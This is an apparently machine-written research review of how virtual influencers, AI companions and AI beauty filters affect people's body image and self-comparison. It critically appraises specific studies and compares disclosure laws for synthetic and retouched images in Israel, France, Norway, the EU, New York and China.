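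The research on dieting and cosmetic surgery covers influencers and celebrities in general and does not single out artificial ones. Pan, Mu and Tang (2022), in *Social Media Influencer Viewing and Intentions to Change Appearance*, surveyed 7,015 women who used TikTok in China. Women who watched influencers more often were more inclined to change their appearance (a correlation of 0.20). After adjusting for age and body mass index, watching influencers accounted for about 4% of the variation in these intentions. Pan and colleagues call the effect "trivial".

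It may be even smaller. Some of the questions asked whether women had thought of changing their looks *because of* something they had seen on social media, so a woman who rarely uses social media would score low almost by definition. Intentions also don't always lead to action. Pan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the intention to diet correlated at 0.47 with dieting. If watching influencers affected dieting only through intentions, and these intentions predicted dieting equally well, its correlation with dieting would be about 0.20 × 0.47, or 0.09.

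About a third of the link between watching influencers and wanting to change seemed to run through self-objectification, or seeing one's own body as an object for others to look at. But the published confidence interval for this path doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

The link was strongest among women who rarely compare their looks with other people's and was not significant among those who compare most, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues expected. They suggest that women who compare often have learned to "undo" the comparison, as in Gilbert's account. A simpler explanation is that these women already wanted to change their appearance and had less room to want it more. The correlation between comparing and wanting to change was 0.44, more than twice the correlation between watching influencers and wanting to change.

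In *Predictors of Acceptance of Cosmetic Surgery*, Di Gesto, Nerini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 305 Italian university women aged 19 to 32 about how often they looked at, posted or liked pictures of themselves, friends and celebrities on Instagram. Women who engaged more with pictures of celebrities tended to be more accepting of cosmetic surgery (a correlation of 0.31), as did those who engaged more with pictures of themselves (0.39). The correlation for pictures of friends was weaker (0.18) and no longer significant after accounting for the other activities.

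The women's openness to cosmetic surgery was linked more closely to looking at celebrities than to looking at friends, although Festinger expected people to compare themselves with others like them. This may be because a celebrity's face is a more useful model for a surgeon. Virtual influencers resemble celebrities more than friends, so the finding gives some reason to watch for an effect on openness to surgery. But none of the women had had cosmetic surgery, and their acceptance of it was low on average. The survey also can't show whether looking at celebrities made women more open to surgery or whether women who were considering it looked at more celebrities.

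Two experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but their results differ. Di Gesto and colleagues describe one in which young American women wanted cosmetic surgery more after seeing Instagram pictures of people who had undergone cosmetic enhancements. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, neither AI-generated nor human influencers changed women's interest in surgery. Attainability could explain the difference, because viewers could get the same enhancements as the people in the Instagram pictures. Differences in sample size or choice of pictures could explain it equally well.

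### Characters that seem tireless, kind or brilliant

AI companions and assistants invite comparisons of ability and temperament more than looks. They answer at any hour, don't lose patience, and can write a competent essay in seconds. A person who measures herself against them may start to doubt her talent or her character.

An AI persona's abilities look unattainable, at least in speed and stamina. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, lost a match to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even the top human player would no longer be at the top. But most people don't feel stupid because a calculator multiplies faster than they do. Lockwood's work suggests that the difference is relevance, since Lee had built his life on being good at Go and few people do that with multiplication. By the same reasoning, an AI system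 that writes well should trouble a novelist more than an accountant.

AI may also improve how people see themselves. *The Comparative Trap* (Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites research suggesting that people count their skill with AI tools, and what the tools produce, as part of their own ability. Someone who thinks of an AI system as an extension of herself may feel cleverer because it is clever. She then compares herself with a colleague who uses it better, rather than with the AI.

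Zhang and Lee surveyed 396 users of generative AI in China, nearly all aged 19 to 35 and most with a degree. They measured how much people tend to compare their abilities with those of *other people*, and whether their AI use was getting out of control. People who compared themselves more reported more problematic use (a correlation of 0.46).

One proposed explanation is that people who often compare themselves fear missing out, so they become absorbed in using AI and come to see it as irreplaceable, and their use becomes problematic. In this model, the direct link from comparison to problematic use has a strength of 0.24. Multiplying the links along the two indirect routes, which both pass through the fear of missing out, gives about 0.11 for absorption and 0.12 for irreplaceability. The fear of missing out therefore accounts for about half of the total association.

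Everyone answered the questions only once, though, so the order of events is an assumption. A person whose AI use is already out of control may worry more about what would happen without it. The survey also didn't ask anyone to compare themselves with an AI system. It shows that people who compare themselves with others tend to have trouble with AI tools, but not that AI tools make people feel inferior.

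Neither Zhang and Lee's survey nor the studies of virtual influencers tested how people react when an AI outperforms them, which would give direct evidence on feeling inferior to AI. An experiment could test this by having participants write a short story in ten minutes. Two equal groups would then read the same much better story, with one group told that another participant wrote it and the other that an AI system did, while a control group would read something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their own talent and write another story. The researchers would record how long each person spent on the second story, and judges would score its originality without knowing the writer's group.

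Losing to an AI in such a test could affect confidence and effort differently. If people treat AI as irrelevant, losing to it should lower their opinion of their talent less than losing to a person would. But they may also see less point in trying, because they can hope to catch up with another participant but not with the machine. A study that measured only confidence would then make losing to AI look harmless, even if the participants had stopped making an effort. Varying how much the task matters to people would also help, for example by recruiting both creative writing students and engineers.

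The evidence on kindness is indirect as well. In *Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections*, an 18-year-old who admired the characters' support for human rights described them as "fabricated to look like an idol for a better person". They made her want to do more for others, although she knew someone had designed them to have this effect. This kind of inspiration seems fairly safe, because most people can support a cause, whereas they can't match an AI companion that is never tired or irritable.

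People might also hold their partners to the standard set by an AI persona. A man who tells a companion app about his day every evening gets a patient, interested reply each time, and his girlfriend, who may be tired from her own day, may start to seem cold. This could harm the relationship without making him feel worse about himself, so a study that measured only self-image would miss it. Researchers would have to survey couples, ideally both partners and more than once, and separate people whose relationships got worse after they started using a companion app from people who started because their relationships were already going badly.

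## What happens when the ideal is an AI version of oneself?

Beauty filters smooth people's skin, enlarge their eyes and slim their faces in selfies and live video. Other AI tools turn a few ordinary photos into a polished portrait. The ideal in these pictures has the viewer's own face, so there is good reason to expect a stronger comparison than with a virtual influencer. But the two most relevant experiments gave conflicting results on whether people feel worse or better afterwards.

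People can dismiss an AI-generated stranger as nothing like them, but they can hardly say that about an AI version of themselves. *Fluid face but not gender* reports an experiment in which people who briefly watched a filtered face move in time with their own began to feel that it was their face.

A filtered selfie also shows the gap directly. A woman looking at a model has to imagine how she would look with clearer skin, whereas a filter shows her in a second. *What is beautiful is still good* compared ratings of the same people with and without a beauty filter, which typically added 1 point on a 7-point attractiveness scale. The filter added more for people whom the raters had found less attractive, so those furthest from the appearance ideal may see the biggest gap.

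### Self-discrepancy theory

In 1987, the psychologist E. Tory Higgins proposed self-discrepancy theory, which links sadness to noticing a gap between who we think we are (the actual self) and who we would like to be (the ideal self). In this theory, a gap between the actual self and the self we think we ought to be leads more to anxiety.

A student who smooths her skin in a selfie could widen the gap between how she looks and how she would like to look. If she posts the picture, she could also widen the gap between how she looks and how her friends expect her to look, and she may worry about disappointing them in person. Bennett suggested that viewers of AI-generated strangers fear what other people will expect of them. That fear is easier to understand here, because the student created the expectation herself.

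An improved picture need not do harm, though. If it raises the student's ideal or makes her real face look worse to her, the result is contrast. If she takes it as a fair likeness, the gap shrinks, which is assimilation. People do seem to accept flattering pictures of themselves. *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021) describes an experiment in which Epley and Whitchurch showed people several versions of their own face, some digitally morphed to look more attractive. Asked to pick out the original, participants tended to choose an enhanced version.

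### The slimming filter experiment

Makenzie Schroeder, a researcher at the University of Missouri, saw a TikTok video in which a woman digitally slimmed her body and described the result as her ideal and her motivation to lose weight. Schroeder began to wonder whether comparing yourself with an altered image of yourself, which she named "social self-comparison", could do more harm than comparing yourself with other people. She and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz tested the idea in *Digitally curated beauty*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

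*Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 187 American participants, mostly white women, with an average age of 36. One group used an app to slim their own faces, another watched a video of someone else using the same filter, and a third gave their own image a blue tint. The blue tint is a useful control because it shows how people feel after simply looking at themselves on a screen.

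People who had slimmed their own faces with the filter compared themselves with the picture more than the video group, who watched someone else use it, compared themselves with that person. They also wanted more strongly to lose weight, saw a bigger gap between their current and ideal body size, and had more thoughts typical of body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with flaws in one's looks. An example of such a thought, given in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025), is "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier." Watching someone else use the filter had some of the same effects, but they were weaker. The stronger wish to lose weight is notable because the filter slimmed only the face and Schroeder considered it relatively subtle.

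*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026), a review of eight studies, gives a fuller account that complicates the explanation. Comparison statistically accounted for part of the effect on the wish to lose weight, but not for the effect on the gap between current and ideal body size, where self-discrepancy theory would predict it. Dysmorphic thoughts did account for part of the effect on the gap, but mainly when the researchers compared the slimming group with the blue-tint group. There is therefore better evidence that a slimmed picture of oneself does harm than that it does more harm than a slimmed picture of someone else.

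The two groups' comparison scores are also hard to compare because they may not measure the same thing. People who saw their own image answered questions about comparing themselves with that image, while the video group answered questions about comparing themselves with another person.

The group sizes are also a worry, with 63 people in the slimming group, 79 in the video group and 45 in the blue-tint group. If the researchers meant the groups to be equal, chance alone would make them this uneven only about one time in a hundred. The researchers excluded participants who used a filter other than the one assigned, and people who like beauty filters may have found it harder to stick to a blue tint. Excluding such people would leave a control group that was happier with its looks from the start. Soman and colleagues found no report of whether the groups were alike at the outset.

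### An experiment with the opposite result

In a doctoral experiment, Niu also treated an enhanced selfie as a new kind of superior figure, but predicted assimilation. Niu reasoned that people easily see themselves in the enhanced picture and would rather think "I can look this good" than dwell on the difference.

The 205 participants were first-year female students at a university in central China. Niu told them they were taking part in two separate studies, one on self-concept and one on selfie apps. During what seemed to be a break in the first, research assistants asked them to check that an iPad's camera was working. For 130 of the students, the camera applied a popular filter that evened out the skin, slimmed the face and enlarged the eyes. The other 75 saw themselves through the ordinary front camera.

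Students who saw the enhanced image were in a better mood and felt better about their looks than those who saw the ordinary one. A test of automatic associations between oneself and positive words showed no difference. The more enhancement students noticed, the better they felt. Niu had expected the filter to help most when students thought it had changed them only a little, since the result would then seem within reach.

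The cover story makes it less likely that students guessed the purpose, which is an advantage over Schroeder's experiment. But the last 55 students to sign up went into the filter group, so only 150 students were randomly assigned. Niu also waited until students had seen the iPad to ask how they currently felt about their looks, so the filter may have made one group feel better, or the ordinary front camera, which few people find flattering, may have made the other feel worse. The mood question was about how students felt while trying the app, so some of the good mood may have been enjoyment of the app.

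The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Niu dropped the questions about body size and measured mainly how students felt about their faces, while Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked about weight. Someone could like her slimmed face and still want a slimmer body. Niu's students were also 19 on average and lived in a country where many camera apps apply a beauty filter by default, so an enhanced face may have seemed normal to them.

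The results could also depend on when people are asked. Suppose a student tries a filter on the bus and feels prettier for ten minutes, then at home notices her skin in the bathroom mirror for the first time that day. A survey on the bus would record a benefit, while one in the bathroom would record harm. Neither experiment asked people again after the filter had been off for a while.

A person's starting confidence may also matter. Soman and colleagues describe experiments by Javornik and colleagues with an "augmented reality mirror", a screen that shows people their own face with virtual make-up. In one experiment, people who already thought well of their looks saw a wider gap between their actual and ideal attractiveness, mainly because they rated their actual looks lower. In another, the gap narrowed among people with lower appearance self-esteem because their ideal became more modest.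 If this pattern holds up, filters could lower confident people's self-image more than insecure people's.

### Children who use AI self-images

The main study of children is *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*. In spring 2025, psychologists questioned 302 children aged 6 to 12 at schools in Mexico City and Guadalajara. All of them used AI filters, avatar makers or face-editing tools at least once a week. Children who used these tools more were less satisfied with their bodies:

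| Daily use | Children | Average body satisfaction (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 hours | 94 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 to 3 hours | 139 | 2.7 |
| More than 3 hours | 69 | 2.1 |

The lightest and heaviest users differ by about 1.25 standard deviations, four times the average effect of idealised social media pictures on body image in experiments. The images probably did not cause all of this difference.

Some of the children may have been dissatisfied with their appearance before they began using AI, since a girl who dislikes her nose has a reason to use an app that changes it. Age could also explain the pattern, because a 12-year-old probably spends more time on a phone than a 6-year-old and is closer to puberty, when many children become less happy with their bodies. The researchers did not record puberty, body mass index or total screen time, and their published regression includes only AI use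 and parents' involvement as predictors.

A cross-sectional survey, which questions everyone once, can't separate these explanations, because each predicts that heavy users will be the least satisfied. An experiment could, but it would be hard to justify assigning 7-year-olds to three hours of face-editing a day.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The averages and spreads imply that level of use accounts for about 17% of the variation in satisfaction, but the reported figure is 9%. The link would still be clear at 9%, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

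### Following people over time

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. Women who were more anxious about their looks in the first survey used beauty filters more in the second, after adjustment for their earlier use (standardised coefficient 0.28). Women who used filters more in the first survey were also more anxious in the second, after adjustment for their earlier anxiety (0.45).

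This suggests a cycle in which anxiety and filter use increase each other. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a lasting tendency to worry about everything could produce the same pattern. Oddly, later anxiety correlated more strongly with earlier filter use (0.57) than with earlier anxiety (0.47), although people's past answers to a questionnaire are usually the best predictor of their later ones.

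*The effects of social media and photo editing applications on body image* (2026) reports that young Australian women who often edited their selfies were more dissatisfied with their bodies, but only when the analysis did not adjust for self-esteem. Low self-esteem may cause both the editing and the dissatisfaction. But if editing lowers self-esteem, adjusting for self-esteem hides some of the harm.

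Frequent editors were also more accepting of cosmetic surgery, and this link remained after the adjustment. An edited selfie shows a version of one's own face that a clinic may offer to approximate, so it is a more practical guide than a picture of a celebrity. In interviews described in the University of Newcastle's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives*, a 20-year-old called Freya said that editing her body in photos had made her want to change it in real life, and that this was why she decided to get lip and cheek filler.

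### Avatars, portraits and future selves

Soman and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from idealised pictures of oneself, and that other digital versions are neutral or even helpful. In a survey of 536 British filter users, those who used filters to look like their ideal self accepted themselves less, while those who used them to show their true self or to turn into something else entirely accepted themselves more. This fits the theory, but people chose their own filters, so those who already accepted themselves may have felt less need to look better.

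The most encouraging experiment involved Memoji, the cartoon avatars that copy an iPhone user's expressions. Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry had 32 students and recent graduates play collaborative games over video calls, once as avatars and once with their real faces on screen. Their self-esteem was about one standard deviation higher when they used avatars, a very large effect. Many people dislike watching themselves on a video call, so part of the benefit may have come from hiding their faces. Most participants said their avatar showed their actual self, and only eight said it showed an ideal one.

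The evidence on realistic doubles is weaker. Fiedler and colleagues scanned the bodies of 60 people and showed each person a lifelike virtual human made from their own scan. People identified with this double more than with a generic figure and judged its weight more accurately. Soman and colleagues count this among the reassuring results, but Fiedler's team did not measure whether meeting the double changed how people felt about their own bodies.

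The gap between image and person may be smaller for AI portraits than for beauty filters. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, strangers did not find people significantly more attractive or likeable in AI-generated headshots than in professional photographs, although they thought the headshots were better pictures. But professional photographs are already flattering, and the experiment measured only strangers' reactions. The person in the portrait may compare it with what they see in the mirror.

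An AI picture of someone looking fitter or healthier in a few years could motivate them. None of the eight studies that Soman and colleagues reviewed tested this. Lockwood and Kunda's work on role models suggests that the picture would help only if the person believed they could become that future self, and seeing their own face might make that easier to believe.

Feeling inspired may not lead to the intended behaviour, though. Niu describes research by Mills and colleagues in which dieters who saw idealised bodies rated their own bodies as smaller and then ate more. The woman in the TikTok video had set her goal using a picture that took no account of her health. A picture based on a doctor's advice, such as one showing a modest change over a year, would be safer to test.

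### Is this evidence stronger than the evidence on strangers?

The evidence of harm is firmer for AI-generated strangers than for AI versions of oneself, because the careful experiment by Tian and colleagues is consistent with dozens of experiments on photographs of real people. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment is the most direct test of whether an improved picture of oneself does more harm than an improved picture of someone else, but it has unexplained differences in group size. Niu's experiment, which had problems of its own, found that improved pictures of themselves made people feel better.

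The claim that an AI version of oneself has a stronger effect than an AI-generated stranger therefore rests mostly on theory. Researchers have not yet settled whether AI versions of oneself are harmful on average, whereas the open question about AI-generated strangers is mainly how much harm they do.

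## What do laws, platforms and advertisers require of AI personas?

Most rules that apply to AI personas require disclosure to viewers that a picture is altered or artificial. Very few limit how thin, smooth-skinned or muscular the person in it may look. The oldest rules concern retouched photographs and mostly do not cover AI-generated people.

### The retouching laws

Israel acted first. *A Matter of Size* (Law Library of Congress, 2012) describes a law that the Israeli parliament passed in March 2012. Models must have a doctor's certificate, issued no more than three months before the pictures are taken, showing that they are not underweight. For adults that means a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 18.5, or about 53.5 kg for a woman 1.70 m tall. If anyone has edited a picture to make the person in it look thinner, a notice must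 cover at least 7% of the advertisement. Both the agency that produces the advertisement and the company it advertises are responsible.

Israel's "Photoshop law" has no penalties, and for years nobody enforced it. *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight* (Gutreich, 2017), a report by the parliament's research centre, describes how the economy ministry had put no one in charge and thought another ministry should enforce the law, while the health ministry considered it a commercial matter. Students at a law clinic looked through the catalogues and websites of dozens of companies and found no notice that met the requirements. Some of the companies may not have slimmed any pictures, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them. *Israel's 'Photoshop law' declares war on 'silent plague of eating disorders'* (Swissa, 2022) describes a 2022 bill that proposed fines of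 up to hundreds of thousands of shekels.

Since October 2017, France has required commercial photographs of models whose figures have been digitally slimmed or thickened to carry the words "Photographie retouchée". The fine is €37,500 and can rise to 30% of the spending on the advertisement, according to French Business Law. Lewis Silkin's *Voulez-vous retoucher moi?* explains that advertisers must find out whether pictures they buy were altered. The law seems to have had some effect on the supply of pictures. On the day it took effect, the photo agency Getty Images banned pictures of models whose bodies had been retouched to look thinner or larger, according to Terms.Law's *New French Law Requires Photoshopped Model Photos Disclosures* (2017).

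Norway's law, in force since July 2022, is the strictest about what counts as retouching. Under the Norwegian Consumer Authority's guideline, advertisers must label any change to the shape, size or skin of a person's body, including the face, whether or not it makes the person better-looking. Even removing one pimple or hiding a receding hairline requires a label. Make-up, lighting and cosmetic treatment before the photograph are exempt, and so is changing the colour of someone's teeth.

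The Norwegian label is a standard mark that covers about 7% of the picture, normally in the top left corner, and stays on screen throughout a film. Influencers must also use it when they are paid to promote something. Broadcasters, editors and publishers can also be liable for showing unlabelled advertisements, and the authority can impose financial penalties. If the authority suspects that a picture has been retouched, the advertiser must prove otherwise, so the authority recommends that advertisers keep the original files.

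Advertising rules in Israel, France and Norway fit AI-generated models badly. Israel's law defines a model as a person who has been photographed, France's covers photographs of models, and Norway's guideline deals only with changes to a person's body. A brand in Norway must therefore say so if it narrows a real woman's waist, but may have no duty under the same rule if it generates a narrow-waisted woman from scratch.

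### France's rule for influencers

France's 2023 law on paid influencers covers invented people. The Official Journal of the French Republic's *Order No 2024-978 of 6 November 2024* (2024) amended it to bring it into line with EU law. Influencers must add "Images retouchées" (edited images) when they have used any image processing to slim or thicken a figure or change the look of a face, and "Images virtuelles" (virtual images) when they have used AI to produce a face or figure. The words must be clear and legible, but the order sets no minimum size and allows an equivalent term. Breaking the rule can lead to a year in prison and a €4,500 fine.

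The duty still applies. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Guide de bonne conduite Influence commerciale* (June 2026) lists both notices as compulsory.

The French rule applies to companies as well as people, so it should cover a firm that is paid to promote things through a virtual influencer. It generally doesn't apply to anyone established elsewhere in the European Economic Area, so an agency in Barcelona could run an AI-generated model with a million French followers and not need the French notice. An agency in Los Angeles that targets French followers is not exempt, and must also appoint a representative in the EU and take out insurance there.

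The same order bans influencers from promoting cosmetic surgery, regardless of how their pictures were made. Few other rules address what influencers encourage people to do about their looks.

### The EU's AI Act

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, kept that date (Ravia and Hammer, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026) but extended the deadline to 2 December for systems that generate synthetic pictures, video, audio or text (Akin, *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act*, 2026). That extension has now ended.

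Two duties matter most for AI personas. Companies that make image generators must put a machine-readable mark in the output, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must tell viewers that it is artificial.

The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, and gives realistic AI-generated personas as an example. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still read the word more narrowly, and a literal reading would exclude people who have never existed.

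People must be able to see or hear the notice without any special tool, so the hidden mark in the file isn't enough. The notice must appear by the time someone first sees the content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. National authorities do most of the enforcing.

The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or fictional, where the notice can be given in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission does not extend this lighter duty to a realistic synthetic influencer who tries out a sponsored product in a video that only shows what the product does. Lil Miquela is a harder case because she is openly artificial and many viewers would not be misled. But the Commission wants companies to consider all foreseeable viewers, including children and people who know little about AI, so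 her posts could need a label if some of them would take her for a real person.

The duty doesn't cover non-professional uses of AI, such as running an AI-generated character purely as a hobby or a teenager slimming her own face in a selfie. "Cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" to an existing picture may also be too minor to make it a deep fake, depending on how they affect viewers' idea of what is authentic. Yet the Commission counts an AI-generated picture of a product as a deep fake if it misleads people by making the product look better than it is. An advert's AI-generated picture of a skin cream may therefore be treated more strictly than retouching of the model's skin.

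The Commission is firmer about the separate duty of companies that make editing tools. Their software must mark the result when it changes a person's body shape or skin colour, or substantially alters a face. The mark is machine-readable, so viewers would learn of it only if a platform turned it into a label.

Another part of Article 50 requires makers of AI companions to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, this duty doesn't apply to virtual try-on tools, which show shoppers how clothes would look on them, because these tools don't count as interacting with people.

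### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York's law is the only one of these written specifically for invented people in advertising. It took effect on 9 June 2026 and was the first such law in an American state, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a "synthetic performer" as a digital creation meant to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognisable as any real performer. The definition covers figures made with generative AI or any "software algorithm", so older computer graphics count too.

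Under New York law, a business that produces an advertisement with a synthetic performer must "conspicuously disclose" it, if the business actually knows that the performer is there. The law doesn't specify the disclosure's size, position or wording. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which are small sums for a national fashion brand. The law gives viewers no express right to sue, so the state's attorney general would probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

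Magazines, broadcasters and billboard owners are not liable for advertisements they carry, unlike in Norway. Advertisements for films, games and other expressive works are exempt if the figure appears in the work in the same way.

### China's labelling measures

China's rules have the widest scope. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect that September. They apply to AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video in general, whether or not a person in a picture resembles anyone real.

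China's labelling rules give duties to more parties than the European or American rules do. Services that generate faces or realistic scenes must add a visible label and put a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one or suspect that a picture is AI-generated. A national standard that came into force at the same time requires the height of the label's text on a picture to be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side.

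Users can get around the visible label by asking a service for a copy without it. The service may supply one after making the user responsible for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months. The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws.

### Meta and TikTok

Platforms' own rules also cover people whom the laws miss, such as hobbyists. These rules change often, and the details here are as of 2025. Meta required users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio made or altered with AI. It did not require users to label still pictures, which are most of what AI-generated models post on Instagram, but it added an "AI info" label when it detected signals that AI tools leave in a file. Advertisements made with Meta's own AI tools had the label next to the word "Sponsored" if the picture included a photorealistic person, and otherwise in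 a menu that few people open.

TikTok required labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and added some automatically when a file's metadata marked it as AI-generated. Both companies depend on users being honest or on metadata that a screenshot removes. An operator who wants a character to pass as real has a reason to leave off the label and remove the metadata.

TikTok went beyond labels in November 2024, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from using some filters that change their looks, such as those that enlarge the eyes or plump the lips. The restriction applies to young people's own faces and not to the AI personas in their feeds.

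### What companies choose to do

The Guess advertisement in the August 2025 *Vogue* shows how little companies had to disclose before the new laws. It featured a blonde AI-generated model, and a line of small print credited the agency Seraphinne Vallora and mentioned AI. Many readers learned that the model was AI-generated from news coverage. If Guess ran the same page in New York now, it would have to disclose the model conspicuously, and a line that many readers missed would be hard to defend, though *Vogue* would not be liable.

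Other brands have promised not to use such models. Dove said in 2024 that it would never use AI to create or replace real women in its advertising. Aerie, which had already given up retouching, promised in October 2025 not to use AI-generated bodies or people. Unlike a label, these promises change the images customers see. But a company can drop them when it likes, and brands that sell themselves on realistic bodies have the most to gain by making them. A pledge not to use AI also doesn't commit a brand to hiring ordinary-looking people.

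### What the rules cover

The laws differ most in how they treat a retouched real person and an invented one:

| Rule | Retouched picture of a real person | Wholly invented person |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, advertising | Label if slimmed | Not mentioned |
| France, advertising | Label if slimmed or thickened | Not mentioned |
| Norway, advertising | Label for any change to shape, size or skin | Not mentioned |
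| France, paid influencers | Label if the figure or face is changed | Label if made with AI |
| EU AI Act | Label if AI changes would mislead; minor cosmetic ones may be exempt | Label if realistic enough to seem authentic |
| New York, advertising | None if the person is recognisable | Label |
| China | Label if AI significantly alters the person's identity | Label |

Apart from the weight rules for real models, none of these laws restricts what kind of body an image may show. Britain's advertising regulator comes closer to doing so. In 2025 the Advertising Standards Authority banned advertisements by Next, Marks & Spencer and Zara because models in them looked unhealthily thin. In the Next case, the camera angle contributed to that impression. Since the regulator judges how a person looks in the picture, it could in principle apply the same test to an AI-generated model, which has no weight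 to measure.

### Should the rules stop at disclosure?

Free expression is one reason to require only a notice. The American law professor Jonathan Turley, quoted by the Law Library of Congress, objected that Israel's law limited the artistic freedom of models and photographers, and doubted that a law restricting airbrushing could be legal in the United States. A notice interferes less because the company can still publish any picture it likes.

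Another problem is that there is no agreed definition of "idealised". Given how flattering Alvero and colleagues found image generators to be, a ban on unusually good-looking artificial people might cover most of them. Israel could use body mass index because a doctor can weigh a human model. Norway avoided the problem by requiring a label for every change, flattering or not, so even removing a single pimple requires one. It is usually much easier to establish whether a company used AI to make a person, and the company knows the answer.

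Even simple rules need enforcement, as Israel's experience shows. A regulator that struggles to check whether pictures carry a notice would find it even harder to judge whether the waist in each one is too small. The British regulator does make such judgements, but on a few advertisements at a time, not on every picture in an online shop.

The main argument for requiring more than disclosure is that labels have mostly failed to protect body image in experiments. The newer laws were also not designed to protect it. The stated reason for New York's law, quoted by the law firm MSK, is that undisclosed synthetic performers make it harder to tell fact from fiction. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the deep fake rule is meant to reduce deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. A company could comply fully with either rule and still show people the same bodies as before.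 The think tank interface made a similar point to the Commission about AI that influences people's opinions, calling disclosure "a useful first step" that does not protect them sufficiently.

Labels might still help indirectly by making companies reluctant to use pictures that need them. This is an explicit aim of Norway's law, and Getty's ban suggests that it can happen. In *Illegally beautiful?*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment with 480 Americans in which notices identifying the retouched part of a picture lowered trust in the brand but had no direct effect on how much people compared their bodies. A brand that expects to lose trust has a reason not to retouch. But if most advertisements come to carry an AI label, the label may stop lowering trust.

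Current rules may make artificial models more appealing to some brands. Israel and France both require medical evidence that a real model is not dangerously thin. A brand that wants a thinner figure than a doctor would approve can generate one, and the law requires at most a label.

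## Which ways of presenting AI personas does the evidence support?

Showing ordinary and varied bodies is the best-supported way to present AI personas, although nearly all of the evidence comes from photographs of real people. Telling viewers that a character is artificial is honest and often legally required, but it seems to do little for their self-image. The other proposals rest on one flawed experiment, research into a related question, or argument alone.

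| Norm | Evidence | Likely effect on self-image |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the character is artificial | Direct tests on AI personas | No clear protection |
| Show varied and ordinary bodies | Inference from photographs of real people, plus one small direct test | Less harm than thin bodies, sometimes a benefit |
| Avoid sexualised framing | Inference from photographs of real people | Little difference |
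| Make the character visibly artificial | One direct test | Perhaps slightly less harm |
| Give it flaws, or a life not centred on looks | Inference from photographs of active women | Some protection if the body stays thin |
| Never credit its body to a diet or product | None | Unknown, but it would prevent a false belief |
| Limit the appearance-focused personas that minors see | None | Unknown, but retouched photographs seem to harm teenage girls |

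### Varied and ordinary bodies

Thin bodies and sexualised poses often appear together on social media, which makes it hard to tell which does the harm. Fardouly, Levin and colleagues (2024) tested them separately in *Isolating the effects of body size and sexualisation in social media images*. They showed ten pictures of women to 194 women aged 18 to 25. The women pictured had either smaller or larger bodies and appeared in either a sexualised or a non-sexualised style.

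Body size mattered more than the style of the pictures. Women who saw smaller bodies became less satisfied with their appearance, appreciated (accepted and respected) their bodies less and were in a worse mood, whatever the style. Women who saw larger bodies appreciated their own bodies more, while their satisfaction and mood stayed about the same. Size affected satisfaction more among women who had internalised the thin ideal.

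Men seem to react in a similar way. Almost half of the participants in the fitspiration experiment by Rodgers and colleagues were men. According to PsyPost, each participant saw ten body-positive pictures, body-positive quotes, fitspiration pictures, fitspiration quotes or travel pictures. The body-positive pictures, which celebrate bodies of many shapes and sizes, improved body image, and men benefited more than women.

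Nelson, Harriger and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of body-positive Instagram posts on body image in adult women*, randomly assigned 205 women aged 18 to 76 to see body-positive, thin-ideal or neutral posts. Women who saw the body-positive posts ended up more satisfied with their bodies than both other groups, regardless of age.

Nie (2026) found the largest effects, in *Effects of exposure to body-positive advertising on body image*. Nie showed 172 Chinese women 15 posts each, either real brands' body-positive advertisements, advertisements with thin models, or natural scenery. Average body satisfaction, on a 100-point scale, rose from 62 to 82 after the body-positive advertisements, fell from 69 to 52 after the thin-model ones, and rose by about 5 points after the scenery.

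These effects are probably overestimated, although their direction agrees with the other experiments. Compared with scenery, the thin models lowered satisfaction by about one standard deviation, more than three times the average effect of idealised pictures on social media. Nie told participants why the study was collecting data, so some may have given the answers they thought Nie wanted. The article also has errors, such as describing a rise in negative mood from 23.0 to 30.9 as a fall.

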